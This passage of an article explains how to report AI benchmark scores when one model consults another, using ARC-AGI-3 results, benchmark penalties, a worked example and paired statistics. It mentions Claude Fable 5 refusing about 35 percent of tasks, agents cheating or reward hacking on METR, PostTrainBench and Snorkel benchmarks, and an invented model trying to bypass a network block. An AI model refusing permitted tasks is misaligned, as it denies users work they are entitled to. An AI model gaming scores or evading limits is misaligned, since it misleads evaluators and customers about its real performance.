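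Discarding the runs favours the agent if it asks for help mainly when it is stuck, because the hardest tasks then disappear from the average. It can also leave too little evidence. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. Rerunning those tasks without access to help would be better than any of the three treatments, if the evaluator has the resources.

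PostTrainBench replaces the score of a flagged run with the score of the untrained small model. This removes any benefit from cheating, but also the credit for honest work in the same run. On the tool-use test, the untrained models average 1.5 percent. If a run there would have scored 80 percent, a flag would lower the agent's overall score by about 1.5 points under the benchmark's weights, or 0.5 points once averaged over three repetitions. The top four agents are only 3 points apart, so a few wrong verdicts could change their order. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may both miss cheating and flag honest runs.

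The penalty also barely lowers an agent's score when its training has failed, which is when both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke the rules. Some agents averaged slightly less than the untrained models, so in a bad enough run the penalty could raise the score. The published instructions omit the penalty, so it can't discourage agents that don't know about it, though it does protect the leaderboard from violations that the judge finds.

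## What a report must state about help

ARC Prize now tests models on ARC-AGI-3 in two conditions. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it select which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a provider built for its own models, such as OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize labels the results separately because Standard scores compare models under identical conditions, while Provider Adapter scores show what a model can do with its developer's memory features.

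The two answers were far apart for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On the private games, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent for about $26,000 in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter. Those two results also come from different effort settings, as ARC Prize's full results show (costs to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
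|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Changing the effort setting moved the Standard score by as much as 45 points but the Provider Adapter score by only 3, so a Standard score means little without the effort setting. ARC Prize runs each test only once, which makes the small differences between the Provider Adapter scores impossible to interpret. It is also unclear whether Astra really plays better with no reasoning than with a little, as the Standard scores suggest.

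The two conditions differ in how they handle memory. Neither adds an advisor model, so both of Astra's scores are unassisted, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell.

### Comparing scores from different conditions

Much of the news coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW (The Next Web) describes this mistake and admits making it too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is an eightfold improvement over Sol rather than the almost thirteenfold improvement the mixed comparison suggested.

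TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. When OpenAI gave Sol much the same memory features, it scored only 38.3 percent on the public games, so Astra itself probably accounts for much of its near-perfect score.

Readers need to make the same check on the near-perfect scores of November 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, in the same column as Sol's 7.78. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent only with the Provider Adapter and scored 70.3 in the Standard harness. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 in the Standard harness, so its 97.72 must come from a different condition, presumably the Provider Adapter. Carbon's score probably does too, since Gemini 4 Argon, another version of the same model, scored 97.5 with the adapter and 49.8 without.

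Even the ranking of the models depends on the condition. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by 2 in the other condition, where both scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models very well. Faisal also reports 72.56 percent for Tufa Labs, which won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition for open-source systems that run offline. That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, but the two systems worked under different rules.

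If an evaluator gave Astra an advisor, neither of ARC Prize's labels would be enough. The result would need its own label, because an advisor can be added to either harness and may have a different effect in each.

Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. In their results, the evaluators separated the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 took over from those that Fable 5 handled alone. Measuring what Opus 4.8 added would require running the same tasks with and without it.

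### What to disclose about a consulted model

One sentence can be enough to explain how two models earned a score together, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Opus 4.8 played the public games, Fable 5 replayed any game that had scored below 80, and the team kept the higher score for each game, for a result of 98.98 percent.

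Fable 5 gave Opus 4.8 no advice, so this was a second attempt by another model, not a consultation. Because the rule was published, readers can see two reasons for caution. Keeping the better of two attempts raises a score even when the second model is no stronger. For example, an agent that wins a game half the time will win at least one of two independent attempts 75 percent of the time. The rule also requires knowing the first attempt's score, which someone using the system on a new problem usually wouldn't have.

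For a consultation, the evaluator should name the executor and the advisor, and give the exact version and effort setting of each and the date of the test. If a figure changes after publication, the evaluator should explain why. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 and found five altered figures. Sol's score on the ExploitBench benchmark had risen from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain any revision.

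Readers also need to know whether the executor, a trained controller or a fixed schedule decides when to call the advisor. In the Zurich experiment, changing this policy and the call limit moved the score of the same two models from 24.0 to 54.7 percent. The information the advisor receives is just as important. An advisor that receives the full transcript can catch a mistake the executor missed, while one that receives only a question depends on the executor to ask about the right thing. If the advisor has access to the hidden tests or a model solution, the score no longer measures problem-solving.

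A call limit gives only the maximum number of calls. Anthropic's example code in *The advisor strategy* allows three calls per request, but an executor with that limit might make none. The evaluator should publish the average number of calls, the number of tasks with no calls, and the number that reached the limit. The report should also list tokens and cost separately for each model, with the prices used. Prices change often, and readers can recalculate the cost from the token counts.

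The evaluator should list the executor's other tools and its network access, since a web search or a code interpreter could produce a gain that readers would otherwise credit to the advisor. Snorkel AI (2026) gives a good example of a narrow network rule for its benchmark of software tasks. It checked past runs to see which sites agents had used for legitimate reasons, such as installing packages, and now blocks all others.

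The same benchmark shows why evaluators must disclose how they handle violations. Snorkel AI's default leaderboard covers only 88 of its 100 tasks, because at least one agent had succeeded on each of the other 12 by reward hacking (getting the score without doing the task). Some scores changed as a result. Dropping a task for every agent is fairer than dropping only the offender's run, since all agents are still compared on the same tasks. But the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the original 100, and more could be dropped if another agent cheats. Scores published at different times might then cover different tasks, so a report must give the number of tasks beside each score.

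### Three runs, and sometimes a fourth

Readers can learn from a disclosure what an evaluator tested, but not what the advisor contributed. To measure that contribution, the evaluator needs to run the executor alone, the advisor alone, and the two together on the same tasks, as Anthropic recommends to its customers.

A report needs the executor's score without advice, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the advice helped. It also needs the advisor's score when working alone, which shows what a customer would get by paying for the stronger model throughout and sets the upper end of the scale for the performance gap recovered. If the advisor alone were both better and cheaper, there would be little reason to use the pair.

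The runs are comparable only if everything else stays the same, including the tasks, the harness, the tools, the time limits, the scoring and the executor's effort. The advisor has no tools when it gives advice, but it needs the executor's tools when it works alone. Its solo score therefore measures a different job from advising, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

An evaluator should add a fourth run, with advice at random times, before crediting the executor or a controller with good timing. A customer who only wants to know whether the pair works can skip this run. The harness can either match the average number of calls over the whole test, as the Zurich team did, or copy the number of calls for each task from the assisted run and randomise only their timing. Copying the number for each task tests whether the executor asked at the right points within a task, while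 matching the average also tests whether it chose the right tasks to ask about.

The fourth run usually costs about as much as the assisted run, and it is wasted if the test is too small to detect a plausible effect. The Zurich team found a 20-point effect of timing on SWE-bench with 150 attempts per condition, but detecting a 4-point effect could take more than 1,000 tasks.

### A sample report with invented numbers

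The models and figures in this example are invented. An evaluator tests whether Model E solves more programming tasks when it can consult the stronger Model A.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 private programming tasks, one attempt at each task in each condition |
| Executor | Model E, version 2.1, medium effort |
| Advisor | Model A, version 3.0, high effort |
| Harness | The same version in every condition, with the full history kept |
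| Who decides when to call | Model E, through an advisor tool with its standard description |
| What the advisor sees | The full transcript, but not the hidden tests; it has no tools |
| Call limit and actual calls | At most 4 per task; 380 calls in all, or 1.9 per task; no calls on 30 tasks, 4 calls on 25 |
| Other tools | Command line and file editing; no internet access |
| Violations | In two assisted runs, Model E tried to reach a third model and the network block stopped it. Both runs count as failures. |
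| Prices | $2 per million tokens for Model E and $5 for Model A, averaged over input and output |

In the random condition, the harness makes as many calls on each task as Model E made in the assisted run, but at random moments.

| Condition | Tasks solved | 95 percent interval | Model E's tokens and cost | Model A's tokens and cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E alone | 84 (42%) | 35 to 49% | 40 million, $80 | none | $80 |
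| Model E consulting Model A | 104 (52%) | 45 to 59% | 44 million, $88 | 7.6 million, $38 | $126 |
| Model E with advice at random times | 96 (48%) | 41 to 55% | 45 million, $90 | 7.6 million, $38 | $128 |
| Model A alone | 124 (62%) | 55 to 69% | none | 36 million, $180 | $180 |

The intervals for Model E with and without advice overlap, and a reader might conclude that the 10-point gain could easily be luck. But each interval allows for the possibility that the evaluator happened to pick easy or hard tasks, and both conditions used the same tasks. A paired comparison removes most of that uncertainty by looking at each task twice:

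| | Solved with advice | Failed with advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved alone** | 70 | 14 |
| **Failed alone** | 34 | 82 |

Only the 48 tasks with different outcomes affect the size of the gain. Advice went with 34 new successes and 14 new failures, for a net gain of 20 tasks out of 200. If *b* is the number of new successes, *c* the number of new failures and *n* the number of tasks, then

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

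Here the standard error is √(48 − 2) / 200, or 3.4 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 3.4 to 16.6 points. If the evaluator had treated the two runs as unrelated, the interval would have been 0.3 to 19.7 points.

The 14 new failures don't prove that the advice did harm on those tasks, and the advice may not have caused all 34 new successes. Liu and Han found that rerunning hard programming tasks changed 13 percent of the results. At that rate, a rerun alone would change the results of 26 tasks out of 200.

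Published benchmarks often give an interval for each score but no paired comparison. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) includes results from another benchmark, APEX-Agents, on which Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6 percent, plus or minus 3.9 points, and Fable 5 scored 45.0, plus or minus 4.1. If the two results were independent, the 4.6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 5.7 points. Comparing the models task by task might show which is better, without any more model calls.

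The invented data support this sentence: "On these 200 tasks, Model E solved 52 percent when it could consult Model A and 42 percent when it worked alone, a gain of 10 points (95 percent interval 3 to 17)." The sentence names both models, gives both scores and limits the claim to the tasks tested.

The results do not support the claim that Model E gained 10 points because it knows when to ask for help. With advice at random times, it solved 48 percent of tasks. It solved 26 tasks only when it chose when to ask, and 18 only when the advice came at random times. That is a difference of 4 points in favor of its own timing, with an interval from −2.5 to 10.5, so choosing when to ask may have helped a good deal or not at all.

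The cost figures matter most to a customer. Adding the advisor costs $46 more and solves 20 more tasks, or $2.30 per additional task. Using Model A for everything costs another $54 and solves another 20 tasks, or $2.70 per additional task. A customer who values a solved task at $10 should probably skip the advisor and use Model A for everything. The first two rows of results are not enough to reach this conclusion.

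Both runs flagged for violations produced working programs, and counting them as successes would have raised the assisted score only from 52 to 53 percent. The intervals don't account for changes to the harness or prompt, which could move the scores more than chance would.

### Cost, secrecy and the demand for one number

The strongest practical complaint about all this is the price. In the invented example, the assisted run costs $126 and the other three add $388. Real tests can cost far more. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra add up to nearly $360,000 at retail prices. Each run exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* carries a note that it shows only systems below that amount.

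The Astra figures suggest a way to pay for runs with an advisor. They cover six effort settings in two conditions for one model. An evaluator with the same budget could test three settings and spend the rest on advisor runs. A smaller group can run all the conditions on one random sample of tasks and accept wider intervals. It can also reuse an earlier solo score if the model version, harness and tasks are unchanged.

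That last condition is easy to break. ARC Prize changed its default prompt when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, inviting models more explicitly to carry information forward. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize did not retest six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000. Saving that money was reasonable, but any comparison between those models and Opus 4.8 now includes a change of prompt. ARC Prize could mark each score with its prompt version at no cost.

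Most of the disclosure takes little extra work, because the harness already records calls, tokens and model names. A group that can do only the assisted run can still publish it with a full description, but it can't claim to know how much the advisor added.

Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. A company that has found a good way to combine models has reason to hide it from competitors, as Sakana AI does with Fugu. An evaluator can respect this and still publish the product's version, the date, the total cost, and the fact that several models took part. The score then applies to the product as a whole. It can help a customer decide whether to buy, but it should not appear in a ranking of individual models. A company that wants to be in such a ranking could show the details to an independent evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.

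The need for secrecy also doesn't justify every omission. According to TNW, two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked up OpenAI's internal hallucination test in the GPT-6 Astra documentation and found that it "doesn't even include the number of test items". That number seems unlikely to help a competitor, and readers can't judge the uncertainty of the score without it.

Many readers will still want one number, which is reasonable, since few people choosing a model will study four conditions. Readers may also confuse the two results even when both are published. ARC Prize released both of Astra's scores on launch day, clearly labelled, and much of the press still compared one of them with the wrong figure for Sol.

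The label is more likely to stay with the score if it is part of the model's name. A leaderboard could list "Model E + Model A (advisor)" on one row and "Model E" on another, so that anyone who copies a row also copies the condition. A headline can include the condition too. Buntz (2026), in *R&D World*, put Astra's 62.7 percent, its near-perfect second result and the adapter behind it in one headline. If there is space for only one score, the evaluator should choose the one that matches the claim beside it: 42 percent for what Model E can do alone, or 52 percent for what a customer gets from the pair.
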